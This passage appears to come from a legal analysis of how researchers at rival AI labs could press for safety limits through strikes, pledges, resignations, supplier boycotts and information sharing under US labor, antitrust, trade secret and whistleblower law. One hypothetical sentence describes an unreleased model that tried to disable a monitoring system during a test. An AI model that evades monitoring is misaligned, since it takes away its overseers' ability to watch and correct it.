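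California gives employees more protection. Section 1101 of its Labor Code bars employers from adopting any rule or policy that controls employees' political activities. Section 1102 bars them from threatening to dismiss employees to make them adopt or abandon a political position. Employees can sue for damages. In 1979 the California Supreme Court read these sections to cover support for a cause as well as for a candidate.

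"Pacing the Frontier" is a very good candidate for this protection because it asks the government to act. A letter that only asked Lab A to cancel a training run would be harder to call political, though a court might accept that it promoted a cause. The law does not require a workplace demand and does not exclude supervisors, so a research manager without NLRA rights might still be able to use it.

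It does not give anyone a right to refuse work. If a researcher signed a letter to Congress, then declined an assignment and was fired, Lab A would say it fired her for declining the assignment. She would have to show that her political activity was the real reason. Employees elsewhere may also have less protection. New York's statute, for example, covers running for office, campaigning for a candidate and political fundraising, but only outside working hours.

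### Resigning together

At-will employees may quit at any time and for any reason, and several may quit on the same day. The legal risk comes mainly from how they organize the departure. An employer that loses a whole team may claim that someone betrayed the company, improperly recruited colleagues, or interfered with its contracts.

Officers face the most legal risk because they owe their company a duty of loyalty until they leave. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a California legal publisher secretly helped a competitor recruit his company's editors while assuring his own company that nothing was wrong. The California Supreme Court held that he had violated this duty. A chief scientist who left over safety without joining a competitor would be much less blameworthy. But the outcome would be less certain if he used company time and confidential salary data to plan the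 exit, or meant to start a rival lab with the people who followed him. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law would govern their officers' duties and has a similar rule.

Ordinary researchers can talk to one another about leaving. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that persuading at-will employees to quit supports an interference claim only if the person persuading them also does something independently wrongful. The defendants, two lawyers who left their firm and took staff with them, had destroyed computer files and misused confidential information. A Lab B researcher who only urged friends at Lab A to resign with her would not have done anything like that. But if a court decided that their agreement to resign together violated antitrust law, that violation could count as the wrongful act.

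California also makes it easy to leave for a competitor. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code makes noncompete clauses void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, state law has also declared these clauses unenforceable wherever the employee signed them, although a court in another state may disagree. Clauses that stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues are probably void as well. A California appeals court struck one down in 2018, but an older decision upheld one and the state's supreme court has not settled the question. These rules do not allow people to work for a rival while their current employer is still paying them.

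Researchers who resign usually lose their unvested shares. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker took part of his pay in restricted stock and resigned before it vested. The California Supreme Court held that he had not earned the stock and that the company owed him nothing for it. Researchers generally keep vested shares, though the company may be able to buy them back. People with vested options often have only about 90 days after leaving to buy the shares, and the purchase price and taxes can be very large. Non-disparagement terms may also limit what researchers say after they resign.

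A joint threat to resign differs from a resignation because the people making it are still employees. If they are asking for better working conditions, the NLRA should protect the threat much as it protects a threat to strike. But if they have signed resignation letters that take effect on a set date, the lab may accept the resignations.

### If the labs reject the demand

Suppose Labs A, B and C all refuse to give researchers the right to decline large training runs, and Lab A plans to begin one next week.

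If the researchers walk out, they need to stop all work. Anyone who keeps reviewing code for an unrelated project, or answers a few technical questions, risks losing legal protection as the Vencare staff did. The strikers would tell each lab that they are on strike and hand over any system that needs constant supervision. Team managers who join them can lose their jobs. The researchers remain employees and keep their unvested shares for the time being, but their stock plan may suspend vesting during the strike. A long strike could therefore be expensive even for people who get their jobs back.

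If the researchers at Lab A refuse only the large run, the lab can fire them as soon as they turn down an assignment. The researchers at Labs B and C are in a slightly better position because nobody has asked them to work on such a run yet. Their labs may not legally fire them for making the original demand, although the labs might argue that a promise to refuse part of the job is as unprotected as the refusal itself. If the Lab A researchers instead stop all work when their manager gives the order, they have a much better claim to be on a protected strike, provided they do not plan to return and repeat the process for every new run.

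If they resign, they have no right under the NLRA to return unless Lab A illegally forced them out. The lab can fill their posts immediately and permanently. The researchers lose whatever has not vested, and those on H-1B visas generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. A cofounder who is still an officer is likely to face the closest scrutiny, especially if his next company hires the people who left with him.

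## When pressure on another company becomes a secondary boycott

The researchers at Labs A, B and C could also try to stop a training run at Lab A by pressuring a company that Lab A depends on, such as the cloud provider that rents it chips. This might work better than a strike, because Lab A could probably replace some of its researchers faster than it could find another data center. But if the researchers have formed a union, such pressure can be illegal even when it is peaceful.

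### What section 8(b)(4) forbids

Section 8(b)(4) of the NLRA applies only to labor organizations and their agents. It bars them from striking, or encouraging any company's employees to strike or refuse to perform services, in order to force one company to stop doing business with another. It also bars them from threatening, coercing or restraining a company for that purpose.

In labor law, the primary employer is the company that a union has a dispute with. If Lab A's staff are in a dispute with Lab A over a right to decline work, Lab A is the primary employer and its cloud provider is a neutral.

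The rules are stricter about appeals to a neutral company's employees than about appeals to its management. According to the NLRB's *Secondary boycotts (Section 8(b)(4))*, a union breaks the law merely by encouraging the employees to stop work, but it may try to persuade the company as long as it doesn't use threats or coercion. A manager is also an employee, so the wording of a request to him matters. A union may ask the cloud provider's head of sales to end Lab A's contract, but not to refuse to process Lab A's orders.

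An appeal to employees can be informal. Labor Relations Update's *No, Unions Do Not Have A Free Speech Right* (2019) recounts that during a picket in 2016, an Iron Workers agent texted and called employees of a neutral subcontractor and gave them flyers to get them to stop working. The union admitted that this violated the NLRA but claimed a right of free speech. The Ninth Circuit rejected that defense, according to Bloomberg Law's *Iron Workers Lose Free Speech Challenge to Secondary Boycott Ban* (2019). A union organizer at Lab A who texted friends at the cloud provider asking them not to set up the lab's chips would be doing much the same thing. Asking them to work slowly would be no safer, because the U.S. Code (2013) defines a strike to include a joint slowdown.

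The union also could not defend itself by saying that it had a second, lawful aim, or that it wanted the provider to withhold only the extra chips for one large run. The NLRB can find a violation even if cutting off business is one of several aims, and even if the union wants less than a complete break. It makes an exception only when the demand is very limited and the likely effect on the neutral company is slight.

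### Injunctions and damages

The Norris-LaGuardia Act's limits on injunctions do not apply when the NLRB acts against a secondary boycott. Duff (2014) explains in *ALT-Labor, Secondary Boycotts, and Toward a Labor Organization Bargain* that the NLRB must ask a federal court for a temporary injunction unless the parties settle very quickly. The NLRB must do this once it has reasonable cause to believe the charge, so a court could stop a boycott long before the NLRB decides whether it was illegal.

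Judges can refuse the NLRB's request for an injunction. In 1980, the dockworkers' union, the ILA, was refusing to handle Soviet cargo. A federal judge in Boston denied the NLRB's request because he thought the boycott was a political dispute outside the statute. The Board later ordered the local union to unload the cargo anyway.

Under section 303 of the Labor Management Relations Act, anyone whose business or property suffers from a secondary boycott can also sue the labor organization. Duff lists lost profits, idle equipment and the cost of extra staff among the recoverable losses. A cloud provider with thousands of idle chips could easily claim damages greater than a small union's total assets.

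Still, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses and the cost of the suit, whereas antitrust law allows triple damages. Courts have also held that plaintiffs cannot sue individuals under section 303. A plaintiff could therefore reach the union's money but not its members' homes, which the hat manufacturer sought in the Danbury case.

Employees who join an illegal secondary boycott can also lose their protection against being fired. In one case, the NLRB dismissed a complaint about employees who lost their jobs after picketing. The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision because it found the picketing was not unlawful secondary activity, according to Labor Relations Update's *neutral employer*.

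### Strikes at several labs on the same day

If staff at Labs A, B and C strike on the same day, and each group is asking its own lab for a right to decline work, every strike is primary. It does not matter that they planned the date together or that the labs' suppliers and customers may lose money, as happens in any strike. In *Moore Dry Dock* (1950), the NLRB treated picketing at the primary employer's premises as primary even though pickets naturally hope that other people will stop dealing with that employer.

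Suppose a technician from the cloud provider comes to Lab A's office and refuses to cross the picket line. The strikers have not broken the law, and the NLRA usually protects the technician too. But she loses that protection if the strike is unprotected, so she needs to know whether the strikers want a right to decline work or only an end to the training run. She can also lose it if her own union has promised not to strike, or if her refusal disrupts her employer's business too much.

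Lab A might also use outside contractors at its own data center. The strikers could picket an entrance set aside for a contractor that does routine server maintenance, because that work is part of Lab A's normal operations. They could not picket a separate entrance for builders adding a new hall while the existing halls kept running.

The strike at Lab B would become harder to defend if Lab B granted the right and its staff stayed out until Lab A did the same, because they would no longer have a dispute with their own employer. Duff warns that employees at one fast food chain could face a secondary boycott claim for pressing another chain to change its labor policies. But section 8(b)(4) applies only if the strikers want one company to stop doing business with another, and Labs A and B may be competitors that do no business with each other. The risk is greater where one lab supplies another,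 as when Google sells computing power to Anthropic.

### Refusing to serve a lab on principle

A cloud provider's engineers might refuse to set up chips for Lab A because they think the lab's next model is dangerous. If their union tells them to refuse, the union may be running a secondary boycott, even though the engineers are withholding work only from their own employer.

The dockworkers were in that position in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Longshoremen v. Allied International, Inc.* (1982). Allied, the importer, relied on the shipping line Waterman and on Clark, which employed the dockworkers in Boston. The ILA had no complaint against any of the three. Its boycott completely disrupted Allied's shipments, and Allied had to renegotiate its Russian contracts and buy much less. The Court held unanimously that Allied had described an illegal secondary boycott.

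The ILA said it only wanted to free its members from the "morally repugnant duty" of handling Russian goods. Justice Lewis Powell answered that many secondary boycotts have this aim. He wrote that if a union can expect its boycott to cause neutral companies substantial losses, pressure on those companies must count as one of the boycott's objects.

The Court also refused to make an exception for political boycotts, partly because judges would often struggle to separate political aims from labor ones. It quoted Senator Robert Taft, who said his committee had heard weeks of evidence without anyone explaining the difference between good secondary boycotts and bad ones. Two months later, in *Jacksonville*, the Court called the same union's refusal a labor dispute, but that ruling only limited courts' power to issue injunctions and did not make secondary boycotts lawful.

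A court would probably treat fear of a catastrophe like anger at an invasion. As with the labor exemption, the engineers' union would have a better case if it asked the provider to let each engineer decline work on large training runs for any customer than if it ordered its members to refuse Lab A's work until Lab A accepted an outside evaluation.

Engineers who refuse part of their work without the backing of any labor organization do not violate section 8(b)(4). But if they keep doing the rest, they are on a partial strike, and the provider can fire them.

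### Leaflets, banners and customers

Unions have much more freedom to appeal to a neutral company's customers. In *DeBartolo* (1988), a union objected to the wages a construction company was paying workers to build one department store at a Tampa mall. The union handed out leaflets asking people not to shop anywhere in the mall until its owner promised that all its contractors would pay fair wages. The mall's roughly 85 other tenants had no right to choose the builder.

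The NLRB considered the leaflets coercive because the stores would lose business. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that customers who stay away because of a leaflet have been persuaded, whereas a picket line can intimidate people. The Court read the law this way partly to avoid deciding whether banning the leaflets would violate the First Amendment.

Lab A's staff could therefore hand out leaflets at the cloud provider's customer conference and urge businesses to go elsewhere until the provider drops Lab A. They could probably put up a banner too. In 2021 the NLRB allowed a union to display a banner and an inflatable rat across the street from a neutral company, Bloomberg Law reported. But it would be illegal for a union to give the same leaflet to the provider's engineers and ask them to stop work.

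Picketing a neutral company is riskier, and conduct can count as picketing even without signs, for example when a union gathers a large crowd to shout appeals at the entrance. But the law lets a union picket a grocery store to ask shoppers not to buy milk from a dairy where workers are on strike. If the cloud provider resells Lab A's models, staff could similarly picket the provider to ask its customers not to buy those models. The picketers could not call for a general boycott of the provider, and the exception would not protect them if Lab A's models made up nearly all of the provider's business.

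### Agreements not to deal with another company

A union cannot avoid these rules by putting the boycott in a contract. Section 8(e) prohibits what the NLRB's *What's the Law?* calls "hot cargo" agreements, in which an employer promises a union not to handle another company's products or do business with that company. If a union persuaded the cloud provider to promise not to rent chips to any lab that began a large run without an outside evaluation, both the union and the provider would probably violate section 8(e). A strike to win that promise would violate section 8(b)(4). In *Connell*, the plumbers' case, the Supreme Court held that the labor law remedies were not the only ones available, so Lab A might also be able to bring an antitrust claim.

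Section 8(e) allows some agreements that protect the employees' own work. In *National Woodwork* (1967), carpenters on a Philadelphia housing project had a contract saying they would not handle doors that a factory had already cut and fitted, since they traditionally did that work on site. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the agreement because the carpenters were trying to keep their own jobs and had no dispute with the door makers.

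Researchers at Lab A could use this case to defend a clause that barred the lab from buying another company's AI system to do their work. They could not use it to defend a clause that barred the lab from buying chips from a supplier that also served a reckless competitor, because that clause would be meant to change the competitor's behavior.

### When a group becomes a labor organization

The researchers could form a labor organization without meaning to. Section 2(5) covers organizations "of any kind" in which employees participate and which exist at least partly to deal with employers about matters such as grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. In *Coinmach Laundry* (2002), the NLRB accepted that a group of about fifty employees qualified, although its by-laws were unsigned and it had no money and no office except one member's house. An employee had testified that the group's purpose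 was to organize and negotiate contracts.

A group can be "dealing with" an employer without formally bargaining. In *Cabot Carbon* (1959), the Supreme Court applied the term to company-supported committees that made proposals about grievances and working conditions. The NLRB generally looks for a pattern in which a group makes proposals over time and management considers them.

One confrontation is usually not enough to make a group a labor organization. The NLRB decided that the Vencare therapists who refused to see patients were not one, because they had come together over a single issue. Kearney (2006), a senior NLRB lawyer, relied on that decision in *Restaurant Opportunities Center of New York*. The center had organized weekly demonstrations outside a restaurant and tried to negotiate a settlement that would have changed how the restaurant promoted staff. Kearney concluded that the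 center was not a labor organization, because its talks with each restaurant were limited to settling one set of discrimination claims.

By this standard, "Pacing the Frontier" did not create a labor organization, since its signatories addressed the government, not their employers. "We Will Not Be Divided" did address employers, but it made a single demand, which is probably not a pattern. A standing association that met Lab A's managers every month to discuss a right to decline work would be much closer to a labor organization. If its charter said it would negotiate with labs over working conditions, that might be enough from the first day, as it was in *Coinmach*.

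A group could also fall outside the definition because of who its members are or what it discusses with companies. A group made up entirely of research managers has no members who count as employees under the NLRA, but adding a few ordinary researchers would change that. An association that talked to labs only about the safety of their models might not qualify either, since it would not obviously be dealing with them about working conditions.

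Duff warns that a court hearing a section 303 suit might use a broader definition than the NLRB does. He advises groups worried about this to avoid regular channels for talking to employers, sustained negotiations with particular companies, and campaigns that focus on one company. The researchers would find this advice hard to follow because they want something specific from three particular labs.

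### What researchers gain and lose by forming a union

A union would strengthen the researchers' claim to the labor exemption, but it would also subject them to section 8(b)(4). That section would restrict them very little if they intend only to strike against their own labs, because those strikes are primary. It would matter if they want to recruit engineers at a supplier or picket its offices.

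A union cannot avoid the secondary boycott rules by saying that its campaign against the training run is separate from its work on working conditions. In a 1965 case about ships' officers and pilots, the D.C. Circuit held that a body that meets the Act's definition of a labor organization is generally one for all purposes under the Act. *Claiborne* would not help a union much, because the civil rights boycotters in that case were not a labor organization.

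Outside activists have more freedom. During a dispute between clothing workers and the manufacturer Farah, the workers' union and an activist group, the Center for United Labor Action, picketed a store in Rochester, New York, that sold Farah's products. The union settled a charge over the boycott, but the group refused to settle. In 1975 the NLRB ruled that the group was not a labor organization because it supported a cause and had never tried to negotiate with the store.

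OnLabor argues that most worker centers, which are nonunion groups that help workers, are not labor organizations, but that one would be if it effectively became a union's organizing department. AI researchers could leave supplier campaigns to a similar group, but it would have to be independent of any union, since section 8(b)(4) also applies to a union's agents.

Researchers who organized informally and persuaded a supplier to cut off Lab A could face an antitrust suit for triple damages, and they would have a weaker claim to the labor exemption than a union would. The supplier's decision to join them would further weaken their position, because they would then have combined with a business. Although a union's boycott of a supplier is more clearly illegal under labor law, members of an informal group could be personally liable for a larger sum.

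### Lab A's staff and its cloud provider

Suppose Lab A's researchers have a union, and Lab A refuses to give them a right to decline large training runs. The researchers then ask the cloud provider to withhold chips until Lab A agrees.

The researchers can write to the provider's chief executive, publish the letter, and hand leaflets to the provider's customers. If the letter threatens a picket at the provider's offices, it goes beyond persuasion and probably violates section 8(b)(4). A message asking the provider's engineers to refuse Lab A's work probably violates it too, however polite the message is. The provider could file a charge with the NLRB, which would probably ask for an injunction, and both the provider and Lab A could sue the union for their losses.

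The answer would change if the provider took over the strikers' work. If Lab A's researchers went on strike and the lab paid the provider's engineers to run the training job in their place, labor law would treat the provider as an "ally" of Lab A. The union could then picket the provider and ask its engineers to refuse that work. Renting out the same chips as before the strike would not make the provider an ally.

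## What employees of rival companies may tell each other

Researchers at Labs A, B and C who plan a strike, a pledge or a campaign against a supplier can expose themselves to legal claims by what they tell one another, even if the plan itself is lawful. A message about a training run may reveal a trade secret or break a confidentiality agreement, and it may later help someone prove an antitrust conspiracy.

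### What makes information a trade secret

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let their owners sue in federal court. Both laws use a definition in Title 18 of the U.S. Code that covers almost any business, scientific or technical information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means. A trade secret does not have to be in a file, so a researcher can disclose one by repeating a number from memory.

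A training schedule fits this definition well. A rival that knew Lab A would finish its next model in March could launch its own sooner or cut its prices first. A bad safety result is harder to classify. Lab A would argue that competitors could learn from it what the model can do, or which methods failed. Its staff could reply that the result is merely embarrassing, and that Lab A is hiding it from the public rather than from competitors.

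Before 2016, the test for a trade secret was whether "the public" knew the information. Now the test is whether people who could profit from the information know it. Something that every leading lab already knows may therefore no longer be a trade secret, even if newspapers have never reported it. But a researcher would be unwise to assume that information is no longer a trade secret just because two friends at other labs have heard the same rumor.

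Confidentiality agreements usually cover much more than trade secrets. Lab A could fire a researcher for revealing confidential information that had no competitive value. It could also sue her for breach of contract, but it would have to prove a loss to recover much.

### Penalties for the person who tells and the person who asks

Suppose a researcher at Lab B asks a friend at Lab A when Lab A's next large training run will begin, and she tells him. She has disclosed a secret that she had a duty to keep. He may be liable as well, because "improper means" of acquiring a secret include persuading someone to break such a duty. He might have a defense if she had volunteered the date, but he would lose it if he knowingly passed the date on to people at Lab C. If he mentioned the date at work and Lab B changed its plans, Lab A could sue Lab B too.

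A court can order people to stop disclosing a secret and to pay for the owner's losses and any unjust gain. It can add up to twice that amount if they acted willfully and maliciously, so a $10 million loss could cost them $30 million, plus legal fees. Lab A would struggle to prove a large loss if nobody had used the information commercially. It might care more about the order to stop disclosure, which could prevent the researchers from exchanging the facts their plan depended on. That order could not bar a researcher from taking a new job merely because of what she knew, and a lab that sued in bad faith might have to pay her legal fees.

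Stealing trade secrets carries a maximum prison sentence of ten years under the U.S. Code, which also covers attempts and conspiracies. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. A researcher who only wanted to check whether Lab A's staff were keeping a safety pledge would have a good defense. Her defense would be weaker if she had written that a delay would help Lab C catch up.

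Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) distinguishes it from ordinary trade secret theft because it is intended to benefit a foreign power. Prosecutors do not have to prove economic benefit or injury to the owner. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A safety pledge is nothing like what Ding did, but employees who want an international pause should still be especially careful about what they tell staff at a laboratory that a foreign government controls.

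### From published facts to training schedules

The risk depends mostly on what a message reveals, whatever the sender's motive.

| Information | What a researcher at Lab A might share | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Published facts and opinions | Her view that the lab's published safety policy is too weak | Very little trade secret or antitrust risk |
| Pay and working conditions | Her own salary, hours and workload | Usually protected under the NLRA, unless she is a supervisor |
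| Internal safety worries | Her fear that the lab is rushing its tests | Depends on how much the details reveal |
| Training schedules and compute budgets | The date and size of the next run | Probably a trade secret, and useful evidence in an antitrust case |
| Unreleased capabilities and evaluation results | A new model's score on a bioweapons test | Confidential and often a trade secret |

Employees can safely repeat published facts as long as they don't add inside knowledge. If a newspaper reports that Lab A will start a large training run in March, Lab A's staff can share the article like anyone else. But if a researcher on the project adds that the date is right, she is giving her friends at rival companies new information.

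California law bars employers from making staff keep their pay or working conditions secret, and it also protects employees the NLRA does not cover. It does not allow anyone to reveal trade secrets. A researcher can tell a friend at Lab B that her team works 70 hours a week, but she should not mention that the team is preparing an unannounced model.

Managers who set pay have to be more careful, because they may be exchanging information on behalf of their companies. In January 2026, the law firm WSGR noted that federal guidelines issued a year earlier treat employers' exchanges of sensitive wage data as potentially unlawful. The agencies had not formally withdrawn the guidelines, but the firm warned against relying on them because the Republican commissioners had dissented. Wage-fixing remains a crime regardless of the guidelines. In 2025, a jury convicted Eduardo Lopez, a former executive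 of a home health staffing agency, based partly on messages about a "mutual agreement" over hourly rates.

It is hardest to tell what employees can share when they discuss safety worries, because people who want others to take a worry seriously naturally give reasons, and those reasons may include confidential information. An employee who says Lab A does too little testing is expressing an opinion, but adding that its unreleased model tried to disable a monitoring system in last week's test reveals an evaluation result. That detail makes the worry much more persuasive, but it also makes a lawsuit much more likely.

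### A pledge that rivals' staff can check

To check whether the researchers' pledge is working, people at Labs B and C need to know whether Lab A is planning a run above the stated size, how much computing power it will use, and who is working on it. Lab A will probably claim that the first two facts are trade secrets and that all three are confidential. The researchers may freely exchange opinions about safety, but they can't tell from opinions whether anyone is breaking the pledge.

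The researchers could report only on themselves. A message saying "I have kept my promise" reveals almost nothing about Lab A, but from "I turned down an assignment this week" everyone can infer that a large run has begun or is about to. They could instead post a regular note saying that nobody has asked them to work on such a run, and stop posting when someone does. Internet companies have used this device, known as a warrant canary, to hint at secret government demands. But a court could easily treat this prearranged silence as a disclosure.

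Outside estimates are safer, because trade secret law allows anyone to work out a secret independently. Analysts can use satellite images and building permits to estimate how much power a data center can draw. But in *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit held under Texas law that photographers could be liable for photographing an unfinished chemical plant from the air. Commercial images of a finished data center are unlikely to create the same liability, but they cannot show what Lab A is training there. A Lab A researcher who confirms an analyst's estimate may be disclosing the real figure.

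Lab A could solve the trade secret problem by giving permission, since disclosure is misappropriation only if the owner has not consented. It could publish its training plans or let an independent evaluator report on them. But once the labs authorize these exchanges, they tell their competitors what they plan to build and when. A researcher who shares a schedule with permission avoids the trade secret claim she would otherwise risk, but she may help to create an antitrust case against her employer.

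### When shared plans become evidence of a conspiracy

Competitors can break Section 1 by exchanging information, even without promising one another anything specific. In *Container Corporation* (1969), companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the Southeast gave one another their latest prices on request. The Supreme Court found a violation because the exchange had kept prices from falling. It held in *Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not per se illegal, since they can make a market more efficient.

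In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), the Second Circuit revived a lawsuit against oil companies that had shared detailed salary data, and explained which exchanges of information are most suspicious. An exchange is more suspicious when it covers future plans rather than old figures, when it gives details about particular companies rather than averages, and when it is private rather than published. A private message giving the date of Lab A's next run would be suspicious on all three grounds. By these criteria, a published survey in which staff at many labs anonymously say how worried they are would raise little suspicion.

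These cases concerned companies that chose to share information. If a researcher reveals Lab A's schedule against its wishes, Lab A has not exchanged anything. But a plaintiff could use her message against the researchers, especially if it said she would refuse only if they did. The plaintiff could also use it against the labs if it reached someone who helped decide when to train a model. If a research director at Lab B read in the group chat that Lab A had postponed its training run, and then persuaded her executives to wait, the labs' delays would look much less independent than if she had read about the postponement in a newspaper.

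Talking to competitors is not enough to prove a conspiracy. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that taking part in trade association meetings where companies exchange information does not by itself suggest an illegal agreement. Researchers who meet to discuss alignment methods or compare views on regulation should be able to rely on the same principle. Their position would be stronger if they adopted and followed a written rule against discussing launch dates and unreleased models.

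Disappearing messages offer limited protection. Anyone in a chat can keep a screenshot, and a court can penalize people who delete messages after they expect a lawsuit. Destroying messages to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, longer than the maximum for violating the Sherman Act.

The labs' chief executives disagree about how much they may discuss. In his September essay, Dario Amodei said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work, according to Huamani. Altman may be right about sharing test methods, but sharing release plans would be much riskier.

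### What the antitrust agencies say about such exchanges

Federal antitrust agencies currently offer no general safe harbor for exchanges of information between competitors. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in 2024, and had earlier withdrawn policy statements for health care that protected some exchanges, according to DLA Piper. Those statements generally protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and combined figures from at least five providers, so that nobody could identify an individual provider. Meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection, but they would still be a sensible model for a survey of AI staff.

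The FTC and the Justice Department have asked whether information and data sharing need new guidance. They were still revising their guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Enforcement continues in the meantime. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted American AI to succeed but also wanted to make sure that "people and companies" did not break the rules on sharing information. He was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In its comments to the agencies, the think tank American Action Forum cited the department's settlement with Agri Stats. The company was accused of distributing sensitive data that helped meat producers raise prices and cut output.

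Using new technology would not change the analysis. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department has told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go. If researchers gave their labs' schedules to an AI assistant that warned everyone when a large run was coming, they would still be exchanging the schedules.

This uncertainty already limits contact between employees. Schnabel and Crane report that staff at leading developers often say privately that antitrust fears among company lawyers are a central reason the staff do not collaborate more. In their view, the law is too unclear for those lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, in which a developer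 trains a model on a rival's outputs. The lawyers may be overcautious. Schnabel and Crane also have an interest in the argument, because they helped develop the proposal behind a bill on the subject. But a researcher who ignores her company's rule against such contact gives the company a reason to fire her, unless the rule violates the NLRA.

That bill is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, introduced in July. It would protect companies that share information about listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a serious loss of human control over AI. According to Schnabel and Crane, it would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing models, provided the companies notified the Justice Department first. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger.

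Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Even if the July bill passed, it would not help a researcher who revealed Lab A's schedule without permission, because it would change antitrust law but not her duty of confidentiality.

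### Telling a regulator, a lawyer or a rival's employee

Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report a problem to the authorities or to someone inside their company, so an employee who tells a friend at a rival lab may not be protected.

The broadest exception in trade secret law is section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's title on crimes. It gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also put the secret in a court filing if they file it under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees, and employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it did not notify.

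Because of the word "solely", the researchers would probably not have immunity if they hired one lawyer to check the pledge, told her about every large run, and asked her to announce only whether people were keeping their promises. They would be telling her in order to monitor a private agreement. She also could not lawfully pass Lab A's secrets on to staff at Lab B.

Section 1833(b) covers liability under trade secret law and does not mention claims for breach of contract, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that would silence someone reporting a crime. It does not stop an employer from firing the employee or excuse hacking into files. It also does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so an American researcher who gave secret test results to Britain's AI Security Institute could not rely on it.

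The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission's staff. The commission has enforced it against both private and public companies. The rule could help an employee report that Lab A had told investors a model passed tests it had failed. It would not help if Lab A were taking a terrible risk but had described it honestly, and it does not cover messages to other researchers.

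California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but the conduct creating the danger does not have to break any other law.

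SB 53 protects only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester is covered, but an engineer who speeds up training code may not be. Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. A safety researcher at a rival company has no such authority, so SB 53 does not protect employees who report the problem to that researcher.

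SB 53 also makes section 1833(b) more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who thinks Lab A has broken its framework can report a suspected violation of law, even if the whistleblower provisions don't cover her job. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but that is too late to check a pledge about training.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would make waivers of its protections unenforceable, keep employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, and allow double back pay. It was still before Congress in early 2026, and like the July antitrust bill it will lapse in January if it has not passed. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress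 and people inside the company, so it would not cover telling a competitor's staff either.

The NLRA is the only one of these laws that clearly protects some conversations with rivals' employees. It protects discussions of pay, hours, staffing and other working conditions. In *Stericycle* (2023), the NLRB held that a work rule is presumptively unlawful if employees could reasonably read it as restricting their rights under the Act. The employer can defend the rule by showing that a narrower one would not protect a legitimate interest. A rule against revealing training plans would probably be upheld, but a rule against discussing "any internal matter" with outsiders probably would not.

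In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board held that an employer may not even offer a severance agreement that broadly requires employees to keep the agreement confidential. In 2025, the acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly. Both decisions appear to have survived at least until late September 2026, when the Board's new Republican majority overturned its first precedent, on a different subject. Neither decision ordinarily protects supervisors, and neither allows anyone to reveal a real trade secret.

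### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can be kept quiet by a contract even if no one sues them. In April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo resigned after two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams because he had lost confidence in the company. He refused to sign its exit agreement, though he expected that refusing would cost him vested equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers.

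Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on 17 May. People who signed promised never to criticize OpenAI, and those who refused or later broke the agreement risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from saying that it existed, so former employees could not warn colleagues about it or find out who else had refused. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed.

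The next day Altman said that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. In a memo to former employees, the company added that it never had. If that is true, it kept hundreds of people quiet with a threat it never carried out. Altman apologized and said he had not known about the provisions for taking back equity, but Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including him, had approved them.

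OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Only five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them. In July 2024, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since June. He said it would not enforce the old terms and that people who had signed them were free to say they had.

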